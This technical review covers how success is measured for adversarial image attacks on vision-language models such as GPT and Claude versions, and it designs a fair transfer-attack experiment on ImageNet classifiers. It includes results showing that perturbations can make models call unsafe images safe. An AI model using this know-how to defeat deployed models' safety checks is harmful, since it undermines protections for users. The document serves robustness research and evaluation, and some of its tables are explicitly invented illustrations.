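The success rate of over 90% in the paper's title refers to the last column for the three OpenAI models. For GPT-4o, the similarity rule was even more lenient than requiring a single keyword to match. If both measures used the same images, at least 13 of the 100 counted as similar although no keyword matched.

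Li, Zhao and colleagues then ran a larger test on 1,000 images and varied the threshold. They compared M-Attack with AnyAttack, an older method that trains a network to generate perturbations.

| Similarity above | GPT-4o, M-Attack | GPT-4o, AnyAttack | Claude 3.5, M-Attack | Claude 3.5, AnyAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 86.8% | 41.9% | 19.4% | 21.1% |
| 0.4 | 61.4% | 8.2% | 5.5% | 4.6% |
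| 0.5 | 61.4% | 8.2% | 5.5% | 4.6% |
| 0.6 | 39.9% | 1.8% | 3.1% | 1.5% |
| 0.7 | 39.9% | 1.8% | 3.1% | 1.5% |
| 0.8 | 23.4% | 0.6% | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| 0.9 | 5.6% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% |

M-Attack's success rate on GPT-4o falls from 86.8% to 5.6% as the threshold rises. On Claude 3.5, AnyAttack leads at a threshold of 0.3, but M-Attack leads at every higher one. M-Attack's lead on GPT-4o also changes with the threshold, from about twice as successful at 0.3 to more than seven times as successful at 0.4.

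The results are the same at thresholds of 0.4 and 0.5, and again at 0.6 and 0.7, which suggests that the judge gave only a few round scores. If so, the success rate can depend heavily on whether a score equal to the threshold counts as a success. On GPT-4o, 21.5% of the images count as successes at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.6. If they all had the same score, changing the rule from "at least" that score to "above" it would cut the success rate by 21.5 percentage points.

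Even at the same threshold of 0.3, the rate for GPT-4o fell from 95% on the first 100 images to 86.8% on the 1,000, and the rate for Claude 3.5 fell from 29% to 19.4%. Chance would rarely produce gaps this large. One possible reason is that the researchers had chosen settings using the smaller set, including a different step size for Claude 3.5.

Nie and colleagues give the judge nearly the same instructions but require a similarity above 0.5. At this threshold, M-Attack succeeded on 29.1% of images against GPT-5.4, again at 16/255. The rate on GPT-4o was already 61.4% at the same threshold, so the drop from 95% to 29% cannot all be credited to OpenAI. The rest of the drop may be because GPT-5.4 is more resistant, but the target pictures also differed.

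Nie and colleagues also tried thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9 on 19 victims, comparing their own O-Attack with FOA-Attack, a 2025 method. O-Attack had the higher success rate over most of the range, but both methods' success rates fell as the threshold rose, and many approached zero at the highest thresholds. Their main results also include the average similarity, which needs no threshold and was 0.65 for O-Attack on GPT-5.4.

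Similarity scores are also weak because the judge compares only the two descriptions, not the images. The victim model writes both descriptions, so if it makes the same error on both images, that error can raise the score.

### When the model describes both pictures

*Omni-Attack* uses a stricter test for targeted attacks. The victim model describes the attacked image in up to five sentences, and GPT-4.1 decides whether the description fits the original category, the target category, both or neither. The attack succeeds only if the description fits the target category alone.

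In one example from *Omni-Attack*, the original image shows a memorial plaque and the target is a freight car. The victim model described the side of a freight car with graffiti, next to a panel about the history of a church. Earlier studies would have scored this as a success, but *Omni-Attack* counts it as a failure because the description still includes the plaque. It reports substantially lower success rates for earlier attacks rerun under this rule than those originally published.

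In Nie and colleagues' example with the geese, several replies combined the birds with parts of the toy. The researchers take such mixed replies as a reason to judge the overall meaning instead of single words. Which rule is better depends on what the attacker wants. An attacker who wants to plant a false object in a description only needs the model to mention it, while one who wants to hide something needs the original object to disappear from the description.

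When a targeted attack fails, the victim model may still not describe the image correctly. Li, Zhao and colleagues looked at failed attempts by SSA-CWA, an older attack, and counted vague replies containing words such as "blurry" or "abstract". These made up 21% of the failures on GPT-4o, 29% on Claude 3.5 and 75% on Gemini 2.0. An untargeted test might have scored many of them as successes.

*Omni-Attack* also introduces AdvRobustBench, a set of 1,000 items for testing targeted attacks, in which the victim model must answer a question about an image or read text in it. According to a summary of the paper, the benchmark responds to inconsistent scoring in earlier work. For the text-reading items, a language model writes a plausible wrong answer in advance. A judge can then check whether the victim's reply matches that answer, ignoring minor formatting differences, which leaves less room for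 interpretation than judging an open description. On the items taken from an existing text-reading benchmark, at 16/255, the attack succeeded 38.5% of the time on GPT-4o and 19.5% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### Scoring untargeted attacks on free text

Li, Yang and colleagues avoid a single cut-off. GPT-4o compares the victim's caption with captions that people wrote, and the researchers sort the scores into four bands:

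| Score | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| 0.75 to 1 | Meaning preserved |
| 0.50 to 0.75 | Partly degraded or vague |
| 0.25 to 0.50 | Meaning has drifted |
| 0 to 0.25 | Severely distorted |

More than 95% of unaltered images scored at least 0.5, so the researchers treat 0.5 as the minimum score for an acceptable caption. Their own attack, at 16/255, pushed an average of 55.3% of captions below that score, compared with 36.9% for FOA-Attack. The bands also show whether an attack mostly makes captions vaguer or completely wrong.

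Measures based on matching words can improve after an attack even as other measures get worse. The CIDEr score of one victim model, MiniCPM-o 2.6, rose from 47.6 on unaltered images to 57.8 after an attack called AttackVLM, while GPT-4o's average similarity rating for the same captions fell from 79.6 to 61.3 out of 100. The captions for the attacked images may have described the wrong things in shorter, plainer language, like that of the human captions.

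Models also have different scores before an attack. LLaVA-OneVision averaged 82.0 and MiniGPT-4 averaged 63.7. After Li, Yang and colleagues' attack, they scored 43.0 and 16.4. LLaVA-OneVision kept about half of its original score and MiniGPT-4 about a quarter, a smaller difference than the final scores suggest.

A yes-or-no question removes most of the need to interpret the model's answer. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions*, asked each victim model whether the image contained the labelled object, and counted "no" as a success. They used 57 ImageNet images that every victim had classified correctly before the attack. The wording still affects the answer, because naming the object gives the model a hint it wouldn't have when describing the image.

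A model's answer shows the effect of an attack only on what the question asks about. Cui, Aparcedo and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Large Multimodal Models Against Image Adversarial Attacks*, attacked the main object in each picture and asked the models a range of questions. In their stronger test on LLaVA, the image encoder's accuracy fell from 89.21% to 0.15%, but LLaVA still answered 44.60% of the questions correctly, down from 78.43%. The attack did more harm when the question was about the main object. A benchmark with many questions about the background will therefore make the same model look more robust.

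In some applications the model's answer is a decision, so no one has to judge a description. Nie and colleagues asked models whether an image was unsafe. Their attack cut the share of unsafe images detected from 76.3% to 9.1% for GPT-5.5 and from 65.7% to 1.0% for Claude Opus 4.8. They count every unsafe image that the model calls safe as a successful attack, so their success rates would include the 24% and 34% of unsafe images that the models missed without any attack.

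### The gap between GPT and Claude models

In 2025, Claude models looked far more resistant than GPT models. By 2026, the order depended on the attack and the budget. The table gives targeted success rates for M-Attack, its successor M-Attack-V2, and O-Attack, taken from Nie and colleagues' rerun. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) introduced M-Attack-V2 in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, again reporting both keyword matches and similarity.

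| Study | Attack | Similarity above | Budget | GPT model | Claude model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Zhao and colleagues | M-Attack | 0.3 | 4/255 | GPT-4o: 26% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 1% |
| Li, Zhao and colleagues | M-Attack | 0.3 | 8/255 | GPT-4o: 82% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 5% |
| Li, Zhao and colleagues | M-Attack | 0.3 | 16/255 | GPT-4o: 95% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 29% |
| Nie and colleagues | M-Attack | 0.5 | 8/255 | GPT-5.4: 16% | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 4% |
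| Nie and colleagues | M-Attack | 0.5 | 16/255 | GPT-5.4: 29.1% | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 42.8% |
| Nie and colleagues | M-Attack-V2 | 0.5 | 16/255 | GPT-5.4: 46.5% | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 76.4% |
| Nie and colleagues | O-Attack | 0.5 | 8/255 | GPT-5.4: 52% | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 40% |
| Nie and colleagues | O-Attack | 0.5 | 12/255 | GPT-5.4: 64% | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 63% |
| Nie and colleagues | O-Attack | 0.5 | 16/255 | GPT-5.4: 77.2% | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 81.6% |

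With O-Attack, Claude Sonnet 4.6 looks safer at a budget of 8/255, about equal at 12/255 and slightly more vulnerable at 16/255, a shift that would not show up in a test at a single budget.

In their yes-or-no test, Zhang, Ding and colleagues found a gap similar to the one in 2025, this time with untargeted transfer attacks. Success rates were 92.9% on GPT-4o mini and 71.9% on GPT-5 mini, but 49.1% on Claude Sonnet 3.7, 35.1% on Claude Haiku 3.5 and 31.6% on Claude Opus 4. With only 57 images, each Claude figure has a margin of error of roughly 12 or 13 points, so the results are weak evidence for how the three Claude models rank, but the gap between the GPT and Claude models is too large to be due to chance.

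The choice of surrogates may explain part of the gap between Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o. M-Attack uses three CLIP models. When Li, Zhao and colleagues removed the ViT-B/32, success fell from 26% to 3% on Claude 3.5, but only from 95% to 91% on GPT-4o. (The 26% was measured with the usual step size, and the 29% in the table with the one chosen for Claude.) When they removed the largest surrogate instead, success fell by 29 points on GPT-4o, to 66%, but by only 9 points on Claude 3.5, to 17%. A different set of surrogates could therefore have made the gap much wider or narrower.

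Pre-processing could also contribute to the measured resistance. Li, Zhao and colleagues resized their images to 224 × 224 pixels before sending them to the commercial models. Outsiders can't tell how each service then enlarges, divides or compresses such small images, so they can't separate the model's resistance from the effect of pre-processing.

The service's settings also matter. When Nie and colleagues raised GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from none to high, O-Attack's success rate rose from 64% to 70%. They caution that replies can change when a provider updates a service, and that a result for one version doesn't apply to others in the same family.

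Short model names make this easy to overlook. The "Gemini 3.1" in their tables is a preview of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Their main results list Grok 4.3, but their list of model identifiers has Grok 4.1 Fast. *Omni-Attack* gives dated versions, such as GPT-4o from 6 August 2024 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 20 June 2024, so a later tester at least knows which model to request. If the provider has withdrawn that model, the tester needs the saved replies to check whether a new scoring rule would have changed the result.

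## A fair test of OFA-Large against other victims

One experiment could measure how well OFA-Large resists transfer attacks and also provide evidence on all three views. It would compare four victims that classify ImageNet images in different ways: OFA-Large fine-tuned on ImageNet, a fully fine-tuned ViT-L/16, a linear head on a frozen DINOv2 ViT-L/14, and zero-shot CLIP with a ViT-L/14. The last three each have an image encoder of about 300 million parameters, so they are close in size to one another and not hugely different from OFA-Large, which has 472 million parameters in total.

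### The claim

The tester should write down the claim before running any attacks, because a large grid of victims, surrogates and perturbation budgets will almost always contain some comparison that favors OFA-Large. A suitable claim is that, at a budget of 8/255, attacks made with smaller models related to the four victims fool OFA-Large on fewer images than they fool any of the other three victims.

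The same data can test the three views, if the tester also decides in advance what each one predicts:

| View | Result that would support it | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Large models share weaknesses | Images made on unrelated surrogates often fool all four victims | Each victim is fooled mainly by images made on its own relatives |
| Transfer success is overestimated | Success drops steeply as the surrogate becomes less related to the victim | Success stays high with unrelated surrogates |
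| Most comparisons are unfair | The order of the victims changes with the surrogate, budget or back-end | The order stays the same throughout |

The first two views lead to nearly opposite predictions, so an intermediate result would settle little. If unrelated surrogates succeeded 30% of the time, supporters of either view could claim the result as evidence unless the tester had defined "often" beforehand.

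### The attacker and the surrogates

The attacker in this test can't query the victims, knows that they classify ImageNet photographs, and can download any public model. In their survey of threat models, Suya and colleagues classify an attacker who has a pretrained surrogate by the surrogate's training data, even if the attacker has no images of their own. The tester should therefore list each surrogate's training data as part of what the attacker knows.

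Each victim needs surrogates at every degree of relation. One possible selection is:

| Shared with the victim | OFA-Large | Fine-tuned ViT-L/16 | DINOv2 with linear head | Zero-shot CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same weights | Pretrained OFA-Large | The same ViT before fine-tuning | The public encoder | The victim itself |
| Same pretraining data | OFA-Base | ViT-B/16 | DINOv2 ViT-B/14 | CLIP ViT-B/16 |
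| Same architecture | UniTAB | MAE ViT-L/16 | LAION's CLIP ViT-L/14 | LAION's CLIP ViT-L/14 |
| Same training labels | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 | (none possible) |
| Nothing by design | CLIP ViT-B/16 | CLIP ResNet-50 | CLIP ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 |

The first row can't support a fair comparison. The zero-shot CLIP model isn't fine-tuned, so an attacker with its public weights has the exact victim model, which makes the attack white-box. With DINOv2, the attacker lacks only the linear head, whereas fine-tuning may have changed every weight in OFA-Large and the ViT.

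The second row is better because every victim has a smaller relative with different weights. For the main comparison, the attacker makes four altered versions of each photograph, one on each of these smaller relatives, and the tester sends all four to every victim. A photograph counts as a success if at least one version fools the victim. A real attacker with a single attempt would succeed less often. All four victims face the same files, and each has one close relative among the surrogates. The remaining surrogates show how quickly success falls as the surrogate becomes less closely related to the victim.

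Some of these surrogates, such as MAE, do not produce class scores. The main attack should therefore push features away from those of the original image, which works on all the surrogates.

### Images, budgets and stopping

The tester draws photographs at random from ImageNet's 50,000 validation images until 5,000 have been found that all four victims classify correctly. Fenaux and colleagues instead used the fixed set of 5,000 images on which RobustBench evaluates its models, which makes results easier to compare with that leaderboard. But even the best original CLIP model gets about 24% of ImageNet wrong without fine-tuning, so requiring all four victims to be correct would remove at least about 1,200 of those images. Because this requirement favours easy photographs, the tester should also report each victim's flip rate on all the images that victim gets right.

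Four perturbation budgets (2, 4, 8 and 16/255) would cover most of the range in the literature. The tester runs the attacks for 300 steps on a strong back-end and saves the images after 10, 50, 100 and 300 steps, with the 100-step result chosen in advance as the main one. If success against one victim is still rising at 300 steps, readers can see that the attack hadn't finished. The tester does any tuning on 500 separate photographs, using models that aren't among the victims.

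Equal effort is easier to ensure when comparing victims than when comparing attacks, because every victim receives the same files. To test the third view, the tester repeats the whole grid with plain I-FGSM and checks whether the victims' ranking changes.

### Control runs

Four controls help to explain a low success rate.

**Clean images.** The unaltered photographs go through the same saving, resizing and decoding as the attacked ones. Every victim should get all of them right, because the filter removed the images it got wrong. Any errors mean that something changed between the filter and the test. Such changes can go unnoticed. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues warn in *RobustBench* that even clean accuracy can vary slightly with software package versions.

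Shuffling a perturbation's pixels keeps their values, and so the perturbation's size, but destroys its pattern. If the shuffled version fools a victim nearly as often as the original, the attack is working mostly by adding noise. However, shuffled noise is very fine, and resizing may blur it away. The tester can therefore also add a perturbation made for one photograph to a different one, which preserves the perturbation's texture.

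The altered images should fool the surrogate, the model on which the attacker made them. If they don't, the attack failed before the transfer step. If the surrogate doesn't output class scores, the tester can check this by training a linear head on it or measuring how far its features moved.

A white-box attack on each victim shows whether it resists small changes in general or only those computed on other models. AutoAttack can run directly on the ViT, DINOv2 and CLIP, which give each class a score. OFA-Large writes its answer in tokens, but the tester can score each class name by adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens, then use the 1,000 scores to attack OFA-Large like any other classifier. Scoring every name at every step would be slow, so the attack could track only the 20 most likely names and check the finished image against all 1,000.

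A model that writes text isn't necessarily robust just because a white-box attack has little effect on it. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy*, ran 50 steps of PGD at 8/255 on a zero-shot CLIP ViT-L/14 and reduced its accuracy from 100% to 0% on the images tested. With the same number of steps and perturbation budget, LLaVA with an ordinary CLIP ViT-L/14 still answered 57.58% of its questions correctly. The tasks differ, and the answers to some questions about images are easy to guess, so the encoder may be no more robust inside LLaVA than on its own.

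The table gives an invented set of results at 8/255, as the share of correct answers that each run flips:

| Run | OFA-Large | ViT-L/16 | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Shuffled perturbation | 2% | 1% | 1% | 3% |
| Unrelated surrogate | 12% | 18% | 10% | 25% |
| Own smaller relative | 45% | 70% | 40% | 75% |
| White-box attack | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

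With these figures, OFA-Large would be harder to fool with transfer attacks than the ViT or CLIP, but an attacker with its weights would almost always succeed. The bottom row is also a check on the white-box attack. Someone with the victim's weights can do anything a transfer attacker can, so a white-box success rate of 30% for OFA-Large, below the 45% for transfer from a smaller model in the same family, would mean the white-box attack was faulty.

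It would also help to include a model known to resist attacks, such as an adversarially trained Swin-L from RobustBench. If that model looked no safer than the other four, the test would probably be at fault. The tester should leave it out of the image filter, because hardened models make more mistakes even on images that haven't been attacked. Bunzel (2026) found in *VanillaBench* that hardened ImageNet models are on average 8.52 points less accurate than ordinary models with the same architecture.

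### Why a failed attack proves so little

A model's robust accuracy is the share of images it classifies correctly under every change the budget allows. The accuracy that remains after an attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy, just as the attack's success rate is a lower bound on the model's vulnerability. In the invented table, OFA-Large keeps 88% accuracy against the attack from the unrelated surrogate, which proves only that its robust accuracy is at most 88%. The white-box attack lowers that bound to 1%. Djilani and colleagues note that calculating robust accuracy exactly is generally intractable, so researchers look for stronger attacks to lower the bound.

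Croce and colleagues give a small example with a hardened model and 50 CIFAR-10 images. The model classified 46 of them (92%) correctly before any attack. Ordinary PGD reduced its accuracy to 58%. The first of AutoAttack's components reduced it to 54%, and the second fooled the model on one more image, bringing it to 52%. The estimate of robustness changed with the attack, although the model was the same throughout.

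AutoAttack dates from 2020 and combines four attacks that need no manual tuning. An image counts as correctly classified only if the model withstands all four. A leaderboard from late 2020, RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, includes one published defence whose accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 93.79% on clean images to 0.26% under AutoAttack, and another whose accuracy fell from 91.03% to 0.00%.

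A stronger attack can also change which of two models looks better. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tested hardened models on 1,000 ImageNet images at 4/255:

| Model | Accuracy under PGD, 100 steps | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-50-2 | 48.4% | 42.4% |
| XCiT-S12 | 46.0% | 43.1% |

The WideResNet leads under PGD, but the XCiT, a type of vision transformer, leads under AutoAttack. The AutoAttack gap is only seven images and could be chance, although the XCiT also leads in RobustBench's figures on 5,000 images (41.78% to the WideResNet's 40.60%).

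AutoAttack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy too. RobustBench therefore accepts results from attacks designed for a particular model, and lists the lowest accuracy anyone has found. It also excludes models that behave randomly, have zero gradients or run an optimization loop when classifying, because these features often hinder gradient attacks without making the model much more robust.

By July 2026, the leaderboard was out of date. Bunzel counted 186 hardened models in it, 30 of them for ImageNet, with the newest from 2024. In the ImageNet table published by Croce and colleagues, the best model, a Swin-L, has an accuracy of 59.68% under AutoAttack at 4/255, while an ordinary ResNet-50 has 0.00%. (Bunzel gives 62.12% for another Swin-L, which would put it first, but Croce and colleagues list that model at 58.92%.) The table doesn't include OFA, DINOv2 or CLIP, so a tester has to produce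 white-box results for the four victims.

### How large a difference has to be

If an attack succeeds on a share p of n randomly chosen images, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

At a success rate of 50%, the margin is 3.1 percentage points for 1,000 images and 1.4 for 5,000. At 10%, it is 1.9 points for 1,000 images. The formula breaks down near 0%, and at exactly 0% it gives a margin of zero. If random noise fools a victim on none of 5,000 images, a simple rule is to divide three by the number of images, which gives an upper limit of about 0.06% for the true rate.

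These margins are for one victim at a time. A comparison between two victims can be more precise, because both receive the same images. Suppose that an attack on 1,000 photographs has these invented results:

| | Fools the second victim | Doesn't fool the second victim |
|---|---|---|
| Fools the first victim | 440 | 60 |
| Doesn't fool the first victim | 40 | 460 |

The success rates are 50% and 48%. If the tester had used different images for each victim, the margin of error for the two-point difference would be about 4.4 points. McNemar's test uses the pairing. It ignores the 900 images on which the victims agree and asks whether the other 100 split more unevenly than fair coin tosses would:

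(60 − 40)² / (60 + 40) = 4.0

This corresponds to a p-value of 0.046, meaning that two equally vulnerable victims would produce a split at least this uneven about 4.6% of the time. The formula is an approximation, and an exact calculation from the coin tosses gives 0.057, so the result is significant at the usual threshold of 0.05 under the approximate test but not under the exact one. The tester should choose the version of the test in advance and report the difference with its margin, here 2.0 ± 2.0 points. With 5,000 images and the same proportions, the split would be 300 to 200, the statistic would rise to 20, and chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

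A statistically significant difference may still be too small to matter. With enough images, a gap of half a point would pass the test, so the claim should also include the smallest difference worth reporting, perhaps five points.

**Random seeds.** Many attacks start from a random point or transform the image at random, so results vary slightly between runs. *Auto-ART* (2026), a paper on automated robustness testing, repeats its measurements with five seeds. If five runs of one attack succeed on 48%, 50%, 51%, 49% and 52% of the same 5,000 images, the mean is 50%, with a standard deviation of 1.6 points between runs. A photograph that is easy to attack in one run is probably easy in the next, so treating the results as 25,000 separate images would understate the margin of error, giving 0.6 points instead of 1.4. A bootstrap avoids this mistake by repeatedly drawing 5,000 photographs from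 the set, allowing repeats, keeping all five results for each, and measuring how much the mean varies.

Training also involves chance. The tester can retrain DINOv2's linear head several times with little compute, but can't do the same for OFA-Large. The OFA-Large result therefore applies to the public checkpoint, and another model trained with the same recipe might do better or worse.

Comparing every pair of the four victims on each of the nine surrogates below the table's first row would take 54 tests, six per surrogate. If the victims were equally vulnerable and the tests were independent, there would still be a 94% chance of at least one p-value below 0.05. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. *Auto-ART*, for example, ran 21 tests and required a p-value below 0.05/21, or 0.0024.

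Testing the claim about OFA-Large takes only three tests, one against each of the other victims, so the significance threshold is 0.05/3, or about 0.017. The 60 to 40 split would not be significant at that threshold under either version of McNemar's test. The tester can still publish the other comparisons, labelled as exploratory, so that someone else can check them on new images.

### Judging robustness from gradients

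In 2026, Wang, Luo and colleagues proposed supplementing accuracy under attack with a measure that doesn't require an attack. They argue that researchers shouldn't equate accuracy under one attack with robustness, because nobody can foresee every future attack. Their method, Structural Gradient Alignment, assumes that a robust model is sensitive to the structure of an image, such as the outline of a dog, while a weak one is sensitive to scattered pixels.

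The method computes the gradient of the loss for each pixel once, keeps mainly the signs, and draws a map of the edges in the result. It draws a similar map for the photograph, then measures how well they match. One of its measures is the Dice score, where A and B are the sets of edge pixels in the two maps:

Dice = 2 × |A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

If the photograph has 100 edge pixels, the gradient has 120, and 66 are in the same places, the score is 2 × 66 / (100 + 120), or 0.6. The model's final score is the average over several images. These images need no labels and don't have to come from the model's usual task.

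Wang, Luo and colleagues tested 38 systems and checked how often their scores ranked two models in the same order as a white-box attack did. With ten images, the average agreement was 83.72%, where guessing would give about 50%. It rose to 85.36% when they chose the method's settings using models with a known order. Shuffling the positions in the gradient reduced agreement to 62%, which suggests that the spatial pattern matters. The method is also fast. It scored 14 classifiers in 18 seconds, whereas AutoAttack took about 5.4 hours to test one large model on 1,000 images.

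For the four victims in this test, though, the score would be hard to interpret. Nearly all the models in the study had adversarial training, and the two ordinary image models, a ResNet-50 and a CLIP ViT-L/14, both fell to 0% under the white-box attack. The four victims are also ordinary models, and if white-box attacks reduce them all to about zero, the results give no meaningful ranking for the scores to match. The study also didn't test whether the scores predict transfer success.

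The method was also less reliable on the kinds of model relevant here. Agreement was perfect within small groups of ConvNeXt and Swin models, but 78% to 91% among plain vision transformers, whose gradients tend to break up into patches. Across five versions of LLaVA, agreement was 70% or 76%, depending on the images. Wang, Luo and colleagues compared models only within groups that share a task and a similar kind of output, and didn't rank classifiers against models like OFA that generate their answers as text.

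The results also depend on the settings, which can be combined in 4,608 ways. The best combination raised agreement to 97.82%, but choosing it required knowing the right order, which is what the method is meant to find. In one case, the white-box attack ranked a hardened CLIP model first of seven, while the alignment score usually ranked it fifth. Wang, Luo and colleagues suggest that the two methods may capture different aspects of robustness, but the score could also be wrong about that model.

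The method needs gradients, so outside researchers can't use it on GPT or Claude models. It would add little work to a test of four open models, and comparing its ranking of those models with the transfer results would show whether the two agree. It can't replace the attacks, because a model with a high score may still be fooled by an altered image.

### What to report

Another laboratory should be able to repeat the test, or recalculate its results under a different scoring rule, from the following information:

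| Item | What the report must state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The main comparison, chosen in advance, and the smallest difference that matters | OFA-Large against each other victim at 8/255; five points |
| Victims | Exact checkpoints, heads and class wording, with clean accuracy | OFA-Large fine-tuned on ImageNet |
| Attacker | Queries allowed, public models available, and overlap in training data | No queries; any public model |
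| Surrogates | Every surrogate's relation to every victim, with separate results for each | OFA-Base: same pretraining data as OFA-Large |
| Images | Source, filter, number and file names | 5,000 validation images that all four victims get right |
| Attack | Loss, back-end, budgets, steps, running time and stopping rule | Feature attack; main result at 100 steps |
| Tuning | Images and models used to choose the settings | 500 separate images; no victims |
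| Preparation and decoding | File format, resizing, cropping and any limits on answers | PNG; OFA restricted to class names |
| Success | The formula, its denominator and how it combines several attempts | Flip rate; at least one of four versions succeeds |
| Controls | Results for clean images, noise, the surrogates and white-box attacks | AutoAttack on every victim |
| Uncertainty | Margins, paired tests, seeds and the number of comparisons | Exact McNemar test; five seeds; threshold of 0.017 |
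| Raw results | Altered images and each victim's answer to each one | One row per image, victim, surrogate and seed |
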